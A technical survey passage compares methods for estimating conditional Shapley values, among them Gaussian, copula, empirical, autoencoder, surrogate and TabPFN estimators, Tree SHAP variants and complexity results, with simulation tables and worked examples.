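The method draws absent features from this distribution, joins them to the known ones, runs the model and averages the outputs. In the first section's example with correlation 0.9, if $x_2=1$, then $x_1$ has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of $1-0.81=0.19$. Every coalition's distribution comes from the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, so the method takes little compute. But the formula for the covariance doesn't contain $x_S$, so the method gives income, for example, the same variance among 20-year-olds as among 50-year-olds.

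The Gaussian copula method drops the assumption that each feature is normal and keeps only the normal form of their dependence. It has three steps:

- Convert each feature to a normal scale by its rank. An income higher than 97.5% of incomes in the data becomes 1.96, the point that 97.5% of a standard normal distribution lies below.
- Draw the absent features on this scale, using the two formulas above.
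- Convert the draws back, so that a draw of 1.96 becomes the income at the 97.5th percentile.

This prevents impossible values such as negative incomes, but it still can't represent features that form separate clusters, or that move together only when both are low.

The third method, which Aas and colleagues call empirical, assumes no particular distribution. It gives each training point $x^{(i)}$ a weight that depends on its distance from the explained input, counting only the known features:

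$$D_i=\sqrt{\frac{(x_S-x_S^{(i)})^{\top}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-x_S^{(i)})}{|S|}},\qquad w_i=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{D_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr).$$

With one known feature, $D_i$ is simply the difference in standard deviations. The coalition's value is a weighted average over splices,

$$\hat v(S)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,f(x_S,x^{(i)}_{\bar S})}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where the sums cover the points with the largest weights, enough of them to make up, for example, 90% of the total weight. The model still runs on spliced inputs, but the points that count most resemble the explained input on the known features, so the two parts seldom clash badly.

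The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how similar a point must be to get much weight. At $\sigma=0.1$, a point 0.1 standard deviations away has a weight of 0.61 and a point 0.3 away has a weight of 0.01. A small bandwidth makes the estimate noisy because it relies on a few close matches, while a large one includes dissimilar points and biases the estimate towards the marginal value. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, the method becomes ordinary Kernel SHAP. Strongly dependent features therefore need a small bandwidth, but a large one does no harm when features are independent.

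Aas and colleagues choose the bandwidth $\sigma$ with the corrected Akaike information criterion, a standard score that favours a close fit and penalises flexibility. Applied strictly, this requires a separate search for every coalition and every explained input. Using one bandwidth for all coalitions of the same size takes less computation, and fixing $\sigma$ at 0.1 takes the least.

Similar cases become scarce as more features become known, while the formulas for normal distributions work for any number of known features. The fourth method therefore uses the empirical method for coalitions of up to three known features and the Gaussian or copula method for larger ones. Aas and colleagues chose the cut-off of three ad hoc and suggest cross-validation as a better way to set it.

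### Simulations with known answers

To compare the methods, Aas and colleagues simulated data from known distributions and calculated the true conditional Shapley values. They measured error as the average absolute difference from these values, so even a perfectly computed marginal value counts as an error wherever it differs from the conditional one. The simulations can therefore show which method computes conditional values most accurately, but not whether conditional values are the right ones to compute.

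With three features, they trained models on 2,000 points at a time and explained 1,000 predictions in all. One experiment used a linear model and normal features, with the same correlation between every pair, set between 0 and 0.98. Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but every other method beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. At that correlation, the first section's formula for two features gives conditional and marginal Shapley values for the model $x_1+x_2$ that differ by only a fortieth of the gap between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Kernel SHAP does worse than the other methods even at such a low correlation because they are nearly exact in this easy setting.

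The Gaussian method was generally the most accurate when the features were normally distributed. When the features formed two clusters, the empirical method was more accurate than the Gaussian and copula methods, especially when the clusters were far apart. The results were similar for a boosted-tree model fitted to an outcome that changes in steps.

The hardest test had ten skewed features with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and again a boosted-tree model.

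| Method | Average error, ten skewed features |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1.182 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical, $\sigma=0.1$ | 0.307 |
| Empirical and copula combined | 0.236 |
| Empirical and Gaussian combined | 0.199 |

The combined method reduced Kernel SHAP's error by about five sixths. Tree SHAP, which is specific to tree models, did no better than Kernel SHAP. The plain Gaussian method beat the copula. The copula makes a weaker assumption, but its form of dependence was also wrong for these data.

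Aas and colleagues then applied the combined method to a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For features that were nearly independent of the rest, the combined method and Kernel SHAP gave similar values. To make the results for correlated features easier to read, they sorted the features into twelve groups by rank correlation and added up the Shapley values in each. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most according to the combined method was the group that lowered it most according to Kernel SHAP. They trust the combined method because of the simulations, but nobody knows the true values for this customer. The methods would still disagree somewhat even if both were exact, because they estimate different quantities.

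### Two methods based on neural networks

Formulas for normal distributions and searches for similar cases both fail on data such as images. In 2020, Frye and colleagues proposed two methods that use neural networks instead. One learns to generate the absent features, and the other learns the value function directly.

Their generative method extends the variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data and reconstruct it. An encoder $q(z\mid x)$ turns a data point into a distribution over a few hidden numbers $z$, and a decoder $p(x\mid z)$ turns $z$ back into a data point. Frye and colleagues add a masked encoder $r(z\mid x_S)$, which sees only the known features and has to guess what the full encoder would have produced. It receives a value of −1, which never occurs in the data, in place of each absent feature. Training maximises

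$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z\mid x_S)\bigr)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second penalises the masked encoder for departing from the full one, and the third keeps the hidden numbers close to a simple distribution such as a standard normal. To fill in absent features, one draws $z$ from the masked encoder and passes it through the decoder. The hidden numbers serve as coordinates on the data manifold. For the eight abalone measurements, two of them worked best.

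The other method trains a surrogate model $g$ to predict the first model's output from the known features alone. For each training example, it picks a data point $x$ and a coalition $S$, hides the absent features, and penalises the squared error $\bigl(f(x)-g(x_S)\bigr)^2$. It picks coalitions with the probabilities in Shapley's formula. The surrogate never sees a conditional distribution, but squared error leads it to the conditional expectation all the same. Suppose it returns the number $c$ whenever the known features equal $x_S$. Its expected error there is

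$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-c)^2\mid x_S\bigr]=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(X)\mid x_S\bigr)+\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid x_S]-c\bigr)^2.$$

The surrogate can't change the first term. The second is smallest, at zero, when $c=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid x_S]$, which is the conditional value function.

The same equation explains why no estimator can reach zero error. Many different inputs share the same known features, the model gives them different outputs, and a single number can't match them all. Even the exact conditional value function has an error equal to the average of the first term. Frye and colleagues measured the error of each method on held-out data:

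| Dataset | Splicing | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | |

Only the drug-use data had enough exact matches to show the lowest possible error, 0.0436. Subtracting this from each method's error gives its squared distance from the true conditional value function, which is 0.0005 for the surrogate, 0.0100 for the autoencoder and 0.0198 for splicing. For the digits, the lowest possible error is unknown but can't exceed the surrogate's error of 0.0121, so splicing's squared distance is at least 0.0327.

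The surrogate was also more stable. When Frye and colleagues trained each method ten times on the digits, the autoencoder's error varied about five times as much as the surrogate's. The surrogate needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision, because it returns an average directly instead of computing one from samples. But the autoencoder depends only on the data, so it can serve every model trained on them, while each new model needs its own surrogate.

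*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates a further weakness of the autoencoder on small photographs. The decoder produces a whole new data point, and nothing forces it to keep the known features as they were. In the paper's samples, the visible parts of the pictures changed, including the colour of a truck and one of a dog's ears. The model is then evaluated on a different truck from the one being explained. Pasting the known pixels back in would restore them, but the result would again be a splice.

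### When a surrogate memorises its data

Yeh and colleagues also proved that a surrogate can be too good at its task. With a finite dataset $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(m)}$, training minimises, for each coalition $S$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(f(x^{(i)})-g(x_S^{(i)})\bigr)^2.$$

A fully flexible surrogate can choose its output for each distinct set of known values without affecting any other. Setting the derivative with respect to that output to zero gives

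$$g(x_S)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[x_S^{(i)}=x_S]\,f(x^{(i)})}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[x_S^{(i)}=x_S]},$$

the average output over the data points that match exactly on the known features. The best surrogate by this criterion therefore reproduces the exact-match estimate. If every value in a data point is unique, the surrogate recognises the point from any one feature and returns $f(x)$, and all the features get equal credit.

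Yeh and colleagues illustrated this with the model $10x_1-10x_2$ and three independent normal features, the third of which the model ignores. At the input $(3,-3,10)$ the output is 60. The third feature should get no credit under either rule, but exact matching gives each feature 20. A surrogate that averaged over nearby points did worse. Even with 100,000 data points, it gave the third feature more credit than the average of the other two. The data included other points with $x_1$ near 3, which diluted the estimate for that feature, but none with $x_3$ near 10, so the third feature alone identified the explained input. Sampling instead from a smoothed estimate of the data's distribution brought the third feature's share close to zero with more than 10,000 points.

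A value ten standard deviations from the mean is extreme, but the result is a sound warning about unusual inputs. It applies less to surrogates in ordinary use. The proof determines the surrogate's outputs only for known values that occur in its training data, not for new inputs. Frye and colleagues also chose their networks' settings by the error on held-out data. A surrogate that had memorised its training points would have almost no error on those points but a large error on new ones, so this procedure would tend to reject it.

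Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation, meaning anything that limits the surrogate's flexibility, changes the result. Penalising large weights or stopping training early makes the surrogate return similar outputs for similar known values, so in effect it averages over near matches. The strength of the regularisation has the same role as the bandwidth $\sigma$. With too little, the surrogate memorises its training data, and with too much, it blurs real differences between inputs.

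Their other objection, which regularisation doesn't address, is that a surrogate learns the model's outputs only at the training points, whereas the true conditional expectation also covers realistic inputs missing from the data. Sampling methods can run the model on such inputs. Adding unlabelled data to the surrogate's training set can partly fix this, since the surrogate trains on the model's outputs and doesn't need the true outcomes.

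### Which estimator to use

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compared six classes of estimators on simulated and real tabular data. Four sample the absent features: splicing, the empirical method, parametric methods such as the Gaussian and copula ones, and generative methods such as autoencoders. The other two use regression to predict the model's output, fitting either a separate regression for each coalition or a single surrogate for all coalitions.

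Parametric methods were usually the most accurate when their assumptions were nearly right. When the distribution is unknown, Olsen and colleagues recommend a generative method or a regression of the same form as the model being explained, such as a random forest to explain a random forest. The choice also depends on how many predictions need explaining, because regressions take long to train but then produce explanations quickly, while sampling methods do the reverse.

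The R package that *shapr* describes, which also has a Python version, puts these methods behind one interface. The package also reduces a separate error, which comes from sampling coalitions instead of using them all. Whenever it samples a coalition, it includes the complementary one as well. Kernel SHAP weights each sampled coalition by how often it came up, so two coalitions of the same size can get different weights by luck. The package replaces these counts with

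$$w_S\propto\frac{p_S}{1-(1-p_S)^L},$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of drawing $S$ and $L$ is the number of draws. Coalitions of the same size then get equal weights. In earlier experiments by two of the package's developers, these changes matched the accuracy of standard Kernel SHAP with between 5% and 50% of the coalitions.

Separate regressions were often the most accurate option in the 2023 comparison, but training a neural network for each of thousands of coalitions took too long. In 2026, Olsen and Christensen avoided this training by using TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. Its developers had trained this network on more than 100 million synthetic tables so that it could make predictions from new ones. It takes a table of examples and some new rows as input and predicts the new rows' outcomes without further training. To estimate $v(S)$, Olsen and Christensen gave it only the columns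 in $S$, with the explained model's outputs as the outcomes to predict.

The first test used eight simulated normal features and a smooth model with interactions. The parametric methods were the most accurate, partly because they assumed the right distribution or one close to it. TabPFN was the best regression method and beat the generative methods when neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9. The parametric methods became notably worse when the features were skewed instead of normal.

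For real data, they measured error as Frye and colleagues did, using the squared distance between the estimate and the model's output. In this table, the tree-based and TabPFN columns list the best score among the versions that use a separate regression for each coalition.

| Dataset | Model explained | Splicing | Autoencoder | Tree-based regression | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, all features | Smooth | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.213 | 1.142 |
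| Diabetes | Linear | 0.196 | 0.128 | 0.135 | 0.125 |
| Wine | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Census income | Boosted trees | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

On the abalone data, TabPFN had the lowest error and took about 4 minutes, compared with 12 hours for the autoencoder, although TabPFN ran on a GPU and the autoencoder on a CPU. Olsen and Christensen say that TabPFN is only marginally worse where it isn't the best. That is fair for the census data, where it took three days instead of 35, but not for the wine data, where its error was nearly twice that of a random forest and most versions of TabPFN did about as badly as splicing. A random forest's output changes in steps, and TabPFN's predictions were probably too smooth to follow them, which fits the advice to match the regression to the model.

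Using TabPFN as a single surrogate worked less well. The simplest approach, which gave it the full table and marked the absent features as missing in the rows to predict, was among the weakest methods. Olsen and Christensen suspect this is because the synthetic training tables contained few entirely missing columns. Adding examples with the same columns missing helped a lot, but separate predictions for each coalition were usually still better. They suggest training future versions on tables with entirely missing columns.

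### Confidence intervals for global importance

All these methods return a single number for each feature, without indicating how much it would change with another sample of data. Whitehouse and colleagues developed confidence intervals for global importance under the marginal rule early in 2026. In September, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, by Agostino Gnasso, gave intervals for the conditional rule.

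Gnasso's measure is a version of SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which shares out a model's overall performance among its features instead of explaining one prediction. The value of a coalition is minus the average squared error in guessing the model's output from the known features:

$$V(S)=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-v_{\text{cond}}(S;X))^2\bigr].$$

This is $-\mathrm{Var}(f(X))$ when no features are known and 0 when all are, so the features' importances add up to the variance of the model's output. *xplainfi* (2026) describes software that computes SAGE values under both rules. SAGE's developers had proposed their own intervals, but the software doesn't offer them for statistical inference because it is unclear how often they contain the true value.

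Gnasso's method divides the data into three parts. For each part, it fits a Gaussian copula to the other two, so that no data point influences the distribution used to judge it. It then draws random orders of the features and measures how much each feature reduces the squared error when it joins. The obvious calculation has a bias. If $\hat v$ is the average of $B$ random draws, its own noise adds $\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid x_S)/B$ to the expected value of $(f(x)-\hat v)^2$. Gnasso removes this by splitting the draws into two halves with averages $\hat v_a$ and $\hat v_b$, and using the product

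$$(f(x)-\hat v_a)(f(x)-\hat v_b).$$

The two halves have independent noise, so the noise cancels on average and leaves $(f(x)-v(S))^2$. The importance is the mean of these results over all data points, and their spread gives the standard error.

With 500 data points and independent normal features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of 100 simulated datasets, depending on the feature. That is about as close to 95% as 100 datasets can show. The intervals were less reliable when the first two features were correlated:

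| Correlation | Coverage, feature 1 | Coverage, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

At a correlation of 0.9, more data made the estimates more accurate, but the calculated standard errors remained too small. Coverage also fell, to 80% and 88%, when two features were closely related mainly at low values, a pattern that a Gaussian copula can't represent. The intervals account for uncertainty from a limited sample but not for error from assuming the wrong distribution. The method is therefore weakest for dependent features, where the choice between conditional and marginal values matters most.

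Another simulation applied the method to both rules, using the model $2x_1+x_3$ and an unused feature $x_2$ that had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. The true importance of $x_2$ is 1.28 under the conditional rule and 0 under the marginal one. The conditional intervals excluded zero in all 60 simulated datasets and the marginal intervals in only 5%, so the method worked under both rules. A significant conditional importance on real data therefore doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Gnasso found that all eight features were significant in a model of concrete strength, as were all eight in a model of California house prices.

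### What to check when the true distribution is unknown

A practitioner with real data can't calculate the true conditional values, but can compare estimators by their squared error on held-out data, as Frye and colleagues and Olsen and Christensen did. For a given dataset and model, the lowest possible error is the same for every estimator, so the estimator with the lower error is closer to the true values on average, apart from sampling noise. In simulations, this error has correlated strongly with the error in the Shapley values themselves. A single estimator's error is hard to interpret because the lowest possible error is unknown. Comparing the estimator with splicing at least shows whether it has learned anything about the dependence between features.

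An estimator can have a low average error and still do badly on particular coalitions. Olsen and Christensen give every coalition equal weight, and most coalitions are medium-sized. With ten features, coalitions with only one known feature or only one absent feature make up 2% of this average, but about 20% of the weight in Shapley's formula. Reporting the error separately for each coalition size would show whether an estimator does badly on these coalitions. The average error can also be low when an estimator fails on unusual inputs, like the one with a value ten standard deviations from the mean. For the empirical method, a practitioner can count how many training points carry most of the weight. If only one or two do, the estimate is little better than an exact match.

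Another way to test an estimation method is to try it on simulated data that resemble the real data. Before explaining the mortgage model, Aas and colleagues simulated ten features that were skewed like the real ones, calculated the true Shapley values, and picked the method that came closest. This works as long as the simulation reproduces the relevant dependence between features, which can't be checked with histograms of single features.

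Frye and colleagues retrained each network ten times, and an analyst can do the same to check whether the ranking of the features is stable. For confidence intervals, Gnasso recommends comparing the calculated standard error with the actual spread of the estimates. If the spread is clearly larger, as happens with correlations near 0.9, he suggests resampling the data to get a better standard error or reporting one importance for the whole group of correlated features.

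None of these checks protects against deliberate deception. Yeh and colleagues altered a surrogate so that, only on inputs unlike the real data, its output fell as the value of a person's sex feature rose. The underlying model had the opposite bias. The altered surrogate's squared error was slightly lower than the original surrogate's. An auditor who receives a surrogate from the model's owner therefore can't rely on a good score and would do better to train a new one.

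## Tree models and the cost of exact computation

Random forests and boosted trees average or add up the outputs of many decision trees, and this structure allows a much faster calculation than the general methods of the previous section. Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced the calculation, called Tree SHAP, in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018). It gives Shapley values without sampling coalitions, but these are exact only for the value function it uses. Its two versions use different value functions, and neither generally gives conditional Shapley values when features are correlated.

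### How Tree SHAP uses a tree's structure

A decision tree sends an input down a series of splits, each comparing one feature with a threshold, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Because Shapley values are linear, Tree SHAP can compute them one tree at a time and add up the results.

The path-dependent version calculates $v(S)$ from the top of the tree down. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that the explained input takes. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training points that took it. If $n_L$ and $n_R$ training points went left and right, the value at that split is

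$$v(S)=\frac{n_L}{n_L+n_R}\,v_L(S)+\frac{n_R}{n_L+n_R}\,v_R(S),$$

where $v_L(S)$ and $v_R(S)$ are the values of the two branches. The trained model already stores these counts, so the method needs no further data.

Repeating this for every coalition would take $2^d$ passes through the tree. Tree SHAP makes one pass and tracks the proportion of coalitions of each size that reach each leaf. Tracking sizes is enough because the weights in Shapley's formula depend only on coalition size. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, the running time is proportional to $TLD^2$. With 1,000 trees, 64 leaves and depth 6, that product is about 2.3 million, while thirty features have over a billion coalitions.

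The interventional version computes marginal Shapley values from a set of background data points. Take one background point $z$ and one leaf with output $c$. Let $A$ be the features for which only the explained input meets the leaf's conditions, and $B$ those for which only $z$ does. If neither point meets the leaf's conditions on some feature, no splice of the two points reaches the leaf. Otherwise, a splice reaches it exactly when every feature in $A$ is known and every feature in $B$ is absent.

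Now let the features join in random order. A feature in $A$ adds $c$ if it joins after the rest of $A$ and before all of $B$. A feature in $B$ removes $c$ if it joins after all of $A$ and before the rest of $B$. If $A$ has $a$ members and $B$ has $b$, the leaf therefore contributes

$$+c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ to each feature in }A,\qquad -c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ to each feature in }B.$$

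Adding these contributions over the leaves and averaging over the background points gives the marginal values without summing over coalitions. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gave the first complete proof that the algorithm works.

The running time grows with the number of background points, but using fewer makes the estimate noisier. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, avoid this trade-off for CatBoost, a library whose trees use the same split at every node on a level. In such trees, the number of training points at each leaf is enough to compute all the probabilities in the marginal rule. One can therefore calculate the values for every leaf in advance, using the whole training set, and then look them up.

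### A two-split tree worked by hand

Suppose a lender's decision tree outputs 1 (approval) if an applicant has both a job and savings, and 0 otherwise. In the training data, 45% of applicants have both, 45% have neither, 5% have only a job and 5% have only savings. The tree splits on job first, then splits applicants who have a job on savings. Half of all applicants have a job, and 90% of those have savings.

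For an applicant with both, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.45. Suppose we know only that she has savings. The path-dependent version starts at the split on the job. The job feature is absent, so each branch gets a weight of one half. One branch leads to approval and the other to refusal, so the value is 0.5. But 90% of applicants with savings have a job, so the conditional value is 0.9.

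If we know only that she has a job, the path-dependent version follows the job branch and averages over savings using the counts within that branch. This gives 0.9, the conditional value. The marginal rule gives 0.5 in both cases.

A tree that splits on savings first can compute the same function. The table compares all the results for this applicant.

| | Marginal | Conditional | Path-dependent, job split first | Path-dependent, savings split first |
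|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v(\emptyset)$ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| $v(\{\text{job}\})$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $v(\{\text{savings}\})$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| $v(\{\text{job, savings}\})$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of job | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| Shapley value of savings | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.075 | 0.475 |

The two features are symmetric in both the function and the data, and both rules give them equal credit. Their path-dependent values differ by a factor of more than six, and changing the order of the splits swaps the two values.

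The model outputs 0 for an applicant with a job but no savings. The marginal values are 0.025 for the job and −0.475 for savings, and the conditional values are 0.225 and −0.675. The path-dependent version gives the conditional values if the tree splits on the job first and the marginal values if it splits on savings first.

This happens because a known feature affects the calculation only from its own split downwards. Savings make a job more likely, but the split on the job is above the split on savings, so its weights stay at one half. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, describe this as a Markov assumption, under which the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along the path. Even below a known feature's split, the counts reflect only which side of the threshold the feature is on, not its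 exact value. When the features are independent, the path-dependent values agree with both the marginal and the conditional ones.

### Evidence from trained models

Lundberg, Erion and Lee designed the path-dependent version to estimate conditional expectations, but it did no better than Kernel SHAP in the previous section's simulation with ten skewed features. Aas and colleagues, who ran that simulation, called the method "potentially highly inaccurate" for dependent features.

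Frye and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their random forest for predicting LSD use. Tree SHAP's global values roughly followed the marginal ones, except that the most predictive feature got more credit and the others somewhat less. They explain that trees tend to split on the most predictive features first, and that Tree SHAP gives more credit to features with early splits. The job's attribution of 0.475 in the loan example shows the same effect.

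In the loan example, the two possible first splits are exactly tied, so training could produce either tree. Filom and colleagues constructed a near-tie between trees of different shapes that compute the same function of two features. For 27% of the data, the output is 1, compared with an average of 1.74. Their parameters give these Shapley values for those points:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
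| Path-dependent, feature 1 split first | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Path-dependent, feature 2 split first | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Marginal, both trees | −0.40 | −0.35 |

The ranking depends on which tree the training algorithm happened to choose. The feature that the tree splits on first gets the smaller share here, so early splits don't always get more credit. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another pair of equivalent trees for which even the sign of a feature's path-dependent value differs. Marginal and conditional values can't differ between equivalent trees, because they depend only on the function and the data. In a large ensemble, the effects of arbitrary choices between tied splits may average out, but the effect of a tendency to split on the same predictive features first would remain.

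### Estimating conditional values from the leaves

Amoukou and colleagues proposed two ways to get closer to the conditional values. Both rely on the fact that a tree has only a few possible outputs, so the conditional expectation needs only the probability of each leaf:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\sum_m c_m\,P(\text{leaf }m\mid X_S=x_S),$$

where $c_m$ is the output at leaf $m$.

The Discrete estimator divides each continuous feature into ten bins with equal numbers of points. It then finds the data points that fall in the same bins as the explained input on the known features and counts how many reach each leaf. When many features are known, few points match, which is a common problem with exact matching.

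The Leaf estimator uses a looser match. For each leaf compatible with the known features, it takes the data points whose known features satisfy that leaf's conditions and finds the share that fall in the leaf. It then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If we know only that the loan applicant has savings, the approval leaf has a share of 0.9. The leaf for people without jobs has no condition on savings, so every applicant matches, and its share is 0.5. After rescaling, the estimated probability of approval is $0.9/1.4\approx0.64$. That is better than the path-dependent 0.5 but well short of 0.9, because the leaf for people without jobs mixes those with and without savings. The bias shrinks as the leaves get smaller.

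In their main test, Amoukou and colleagues fitted a random forest to 10,000 points with five normally distributed features and a correlation of 0.7 between each pair. They divided each feature's error by the size of its true conditional value and added up the five results. The average total was 3.31 for path-dependent Tree SHAP and 0.90 for the Leaf estimator, or about 66% and 18% per feature. This measure can exaggerate small errors when a true value is near zero, but the Leaf estimator also ranked features better, correctly identifying 94% of those with the highest and lowest values, compared with 86% for Tree SHAP. When the features were independent, Tree SHAP did well.

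The improvement requires more computation time. For 1,000 people in a census dataset with 12 features, the Leaf estimator took about 64 seconds and Tree SHAP about 3. The Leaf estimator's worst-case running time grows exponentially with tree depth, which is manageable because trees in practice are rarely deeper than ten levels.

### What the software computes by default

According to the SHAP library's documentation, the default setting for tree models changed from "interventional" to "auto" in version 0.47. The "auto" setting uses the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. The library's recommended background size is 100 to 1,000 points. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* describes recent releases as defaulting to the marginal rule, but that is true only for users who supply background data.

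Another library, shapiq, uses the path-dependent version by default. Two analysts who explain the same model with different libraries' default settings can therefore get values from different games. Anyone who wants marginal values should supply background data and report the setting. Users of the SHAP library also need the interventional version to explain a predicted probability instead of the trees' raw output, which for many classifiers is the log odds.

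### The computational classes

An exact and equally fast algorithm for conditional values would make these compromises unnecessary. Complexity theory can show whether one is possible by asking how the running time grows with the size of the model, the data and the number of features. The results use four classes of problem:

- Polynomial time (P): some algorithm solves the problem in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.
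- NP: if the answer is yes, there is a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is the partition puzzle, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP.
- coNP: the same, but with checkable proofs for the answer no. A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in coNP.
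- #P: counting the solutions to a problem in NP, such as the number of equal splits. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every such counting problem, and therefore also at least as hard as every problem in NP.

An NP-hard, coNP-hard or #P-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect. Hardness describes the worst case. With ten features, summing over all 1,024 coalitions is easy whatever the problem's complexity class.

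### Two separate costs

In their survey, Chen and colleagues separate the choice of how to remove features from the choice of how to calculate the Shapley values. Exact computation has two corresponding steps, finding $v(S)$ for each coalition and summing over $2^d$ coalitions, and either can make it impractical.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when features are independent, the sum adds little. For any model, computing the Shapley values is then as easy or as hard, up to polynomial factors, as computing the model's average output. Suppose we fix each feature at its value in the explained input with probability $q$, and otherwise draw it from its usual distribution. The average output is

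$$A(q)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}q^k(1-q)^{d-k}\,V_k,$$

where $V_k$ is the sum of $v(S)$ over all coalitions of $k$ features. For independent features, $A(q)$ is just the model's average output with slightly different probabilities for each feature. Computing it for $d+1$ values of $q$ gives $d+1$ linear equations, which determine every $V_k$. Shapley's weights depend only on coalition size, so these totals are all the formula needs. To get one feature's value, we apply the method to the remaining features twice, with that feature first known and then absent.

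The average output of a tree is easy to compute under independence, because the probability of each leaf is a product of the probabilities of its conditions. The averages for linear regression and sums of trees are also easy to compute. But the average probability predicted by a logistic regression is #P-hard to compute, even if all inputs are equally likely. This average is $v(\emptyset)$, so the difficulty arises even when no features are present. The average log odds are easy to compute because log odds are linear in the features.

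The same argument explains why baseline and marginal values stay easy to compute for trees when the data are correlated. In a baseline calculation, each feature takes its value from either the explained input or the baseline, independently of the other features. Marginal values for a finite dataset are averages of baseline values. This independence fails under the conditional rule because fixing one feature changes the distribution of the others.

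Van den Broeck and colleagues show how much difference that makes with a model that returns one of its features. Suppose that feature records a disease and the others record symptoms that are independent given the disease. Bayes' rule gives the probability of disease from any set of symptoms, so every $v(S)$ is easy to compute. Computing the disease's Shapley value is still NP-hard.

The proof assigns each symptom a number from the partition puzzle, with larger numbers being stronger evidence of disease. It sets the probabilities so that a group of symptoms makes the disease nearly certain if its numbers add up to more than half the total, and very unlikely otherwise. If no equal split exists, then for every group, either that group or the remaining symptoms exceed half, and the disease's Shapley value is almost exactly 1/2. If an equal split exists, neither side of it exceeds half, which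 raises the Shapley value slightly. Computing the Shapley value exactly would therefore reveal whether an equal split exists.

Conditional Shapley values are still #P-hard to compute exactly when a finite dataset replaces the probability model, even for decision trees and even though each conditional expectation then takes only one pass through the data. No change to Tree SHAP could therefore make it return these exact values in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

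The proof for the disease model doesn't rule out a good approximation, because it depends on distinguishing 1/2 from a number barely above it, a difference too small to matter to anyone reading an explanation. If each $v(S)$ is quick to compute and lies within a fixed range, averaging over randomly chosen orders approximates any one feature's value to a chosen accuracy, and the number of orders required doesn't grow with $d$. On real data, the error from estimating an unknown conditional distribution will often be the larger problem.

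### Results for the "many" Shapley values

Most earlier complexity results covered only the conditional rule. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compared that rule with the baseline and marginal rules across several kinds of model and distribution. The table combines its findings with those of Van den Broeck and colleagues.

| Model | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
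|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, single trees, ensembles that add or average outputs | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial for independent features; #P-hard for a dataset or hidden Markov model |
| Tree ensembles that output the majority vote | NP-hard | NP-hard or #P-hard | NP-hard or #P-hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | Not polynomial unless P = NP | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Recurrent networks with ReLU units | coNP-hard | NP-hard or coNP-hard | NP-hard |

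A hidden Markov model generates the features one after another from a chain of unobserved states. It can represent many kinds of dependence, as well as independent features or a finite dataset. Tree SHAP's interventional version handles only a finite dataset. Marzouk and colleagues proved that marginal Shapley values for trees can be computed in polynomial time when the absent features come from a hidden Markov model, so an analyst could fit one to the data and compute exact values from it. The same result for linear regression is less useful because its marginal values depend only on the features' means. The polynomial-time results also cover global Shapley values, even though these require a further average over the data.

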